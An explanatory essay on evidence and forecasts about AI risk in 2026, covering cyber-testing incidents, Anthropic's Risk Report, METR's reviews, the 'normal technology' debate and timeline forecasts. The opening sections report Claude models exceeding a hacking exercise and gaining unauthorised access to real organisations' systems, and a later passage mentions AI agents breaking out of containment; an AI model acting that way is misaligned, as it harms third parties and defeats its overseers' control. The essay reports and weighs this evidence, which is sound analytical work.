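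### Do AI systems have harmful goals?

Researchers call it *misalignment* when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. AI systems have behaved this way in tests, though the behaviour is difficult to interpret.

Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs (21%, plus or minus about 12 points), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. This figure doesn't measure how often the model does this in ordinary use, because few users switch off the safeguards and ask it to hack something.

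In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The company later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as serious. This is only moderately reassuring, because in most of those records the model probably had no opportunity to do the same thing. Anthropic's first, narrower search had also missed one of the four incidents.

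A model that attacks a real system because it mistakes it for a simulation may have no harmful goal. According to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, Anthropic at first took roughly this view, telling the US Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of the faulty set-up, but then withdrew from that position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

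The incidents are much clearer evidence about safeguards than about goals. Whatever the models intended, the people testing them had failed to confine them.

### Why METR thought the present risk was low

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The company considers it unlikely that the models are concealing strong abilities, and very unlikely that they have undetected severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent catastrophic harm.

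Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk as of July was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

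The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that were missing from the public version and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

METR's conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but much less so about later ones. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, each improvement removes some of the protection. The judgement would have been more likely to hold for later models if METR had concluded that the current ones were safe because their goals were good or because nobody could get around the safeguards.

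In November METR reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this danger.

### The case that AI is normal technology

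Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against forecasts of catastrophe in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI and that it will change society over decades. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

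They distinguish between the *invention* of new methods, the *innovation* that turns those methods into products, and the *diffusion* of those products as people and organisations adapt to them. A language model is an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. In slides for a talk that shares the essay's title, Narayanan argues that a big gap separates models from products, and that evaluations of a model don't show whether a product is useful. Each stage has its own delays, so rapid progress in models doesn't necessarily change the world as quickly.

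Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A company wouldn't normally let a new system control something important until it had proved reliable at smaller jobs, and those jobs should expose many faults early. To limit misuse, they trust defences outside the model, such as email filters that block fraudulent messages whoever wrote them, more than attempts to build a model nobody can abuse.

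A lot of what happened in 2026 fits this view. AI proved famous theorems while only a quarter of American businesses used it and productivity figures showed little gain. The essay would also lead us to expect the NCSC's advice that basic security would stop nearly all the attacks.

The essay's account of slow adoption applies less well to people who don't need to wait. A hospital needs a system that is right almost every time, but a criminal can try a thousand targets and profit from one success. Criminals also don't need a regulator's approval or their colleagues' agreement. AI companies are another exception. They can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, so slow adoption by banks and hospitals would not prevent any danger that comes from inside a laboratory.

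The incidents in testing also count against the idea that systems will gain access only after earning trust. The models reached real networks because of a tester's choice in one case and a faulty set-up in the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against changing one's mind because of a single product. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them new supporters. By the same reasoning, one impressive model shouldn't drive them away. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it doesn't make the essay's argument wrong.

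### The case for extrapolating

People who expect dangerous AI soon usually start from a trend that somebody has measured. One is METR's measure of the length of task that AI agents can complete. In March 2025 the group reported that this length, at a 50% success rate, had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The best agent had then reached about an hour. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings away:

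- At seven months per doubling, agents would reach a month in about 52 months, or mid-2029.
- At four months per doubling, they would take about 30 months, until the autumn of 2027.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that about 34% of the tasks in the main collection behind the trend have public solutions, which the models may have seen in training. This could seriously distort the length of tasks that any one model is reported to complete, but it may matter less for the trend. If leaks always doubled the measured length, the forecast capabilities would arrive only one doubling time, or seven months, later than predicted. But if newer models benefit more from leaks than older ones did, the trend is too steep.

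Any such trend may stop, as the superconductor record did, but that isn't a reason to expect AI to stop at its present level. Sceptics who forecast that it will are also extrapolating. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so a forecast of little change would have been much less accurate than one of rapid growth.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many of his colleagues considered an AI takeover absurd. They said there would be warning signs if it were coming, such as AI agents breaking out of containment or solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Both have now happened, and Aaronson objects to people who respond by choosing new signs.

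The complaint is fair, because a prediction made in advance is harder to explain away. But an escape from containment is more direct evidence of danger than the proofs are, because we would expect AI to solve great mathematical problems whether it was going to be safe or dangerous. The proofs mainly support the premise that progress will continue.

The most alarming forecasts come from people who have worked on AI safety for years. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports two estimates from Christiano, who helped develop a common method for training chatbots on people's preferences. He puts the chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at 1 in 3 if nobody slows down, and the chance of disaster at 50% if companies go ahead as fast as they can. These estimates combine measurements with judgements about every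 other premise in the argument, so no test result could produce them by itself.

### Why Patel and Erdil disagree

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at almost everything, was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

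The argument uses progress in mathematics to predict progress in AI research. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they were solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that AI has shown little sign of asking deep new questions, but thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes its models better. Persistence and wide reading may be enough to find many such methods.

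Patel supports this with figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that by August Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, daily AI use among the tenth of researchers who used it most rose over the summer from about $1,000 to more than $7,000. These figures show that researchers rely on AI much more than they did, but they don't measure how much faster researchers make discoveries. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has doubled in speed is better evidence of faster research.

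The comparison with mathematics has a weakness. Lean can check a proof with little computation, but researchers may need to train a large model to find out whether a training method works on one. Thousands of AI agents could suggest ideas far faster than a company could afford to test them.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that current systems are impressive but expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel (2026) hosted two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put that chance at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040.

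They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research without many more chips or much more real-world data. Better AI would find ways to use the same chips more efficiently, which would give the company still better AI, and so on. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that this cycle would continue for long.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and a company needs ten doublings, a roughly 1,000-fold improvement.

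| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 2.2 years |
| The same time as the last | 5 years |
| 25% more time than the last | 16.6 years |

Each doubling takes less time if better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger over ten doublings, because no company has fully automated its research. METR's finding shows that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic in October 2026, but it covers only the beginning of the process.

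Erdil's forecast has also moved. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil expected human-level AI to take another three decades. Erdil's new median for full automation is about 15 years earlier, though the two forecasts may not refer to exactly the same thing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discusses a sceptical reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like an approaching superintelligence. Patel agrees that the models still lack basic abilities to learn on the job, which makes them less productive.

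Even if Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on a timetable, that would not settle how dangerous AI will be. They also disagree about how future AI systems would treat people, and about how much we can learn from the mostly good behavior of present ones. Kokotajlo thinks companies will probably lose control of their systems within a few years unless they slow down substantially, but he does not think human extinction is likely in that time. Forecasting extinction requires a further premise beyond loss of control.

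Some of their predictions will be easy to check. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research that year. If it doesn't, that will be strong evidence against Kokotajlo's dates but much weaker evidence against the rest of the forecast, just as Brin's missed date in 2017 turned out to be poor evidence that cars would never drive themselves.
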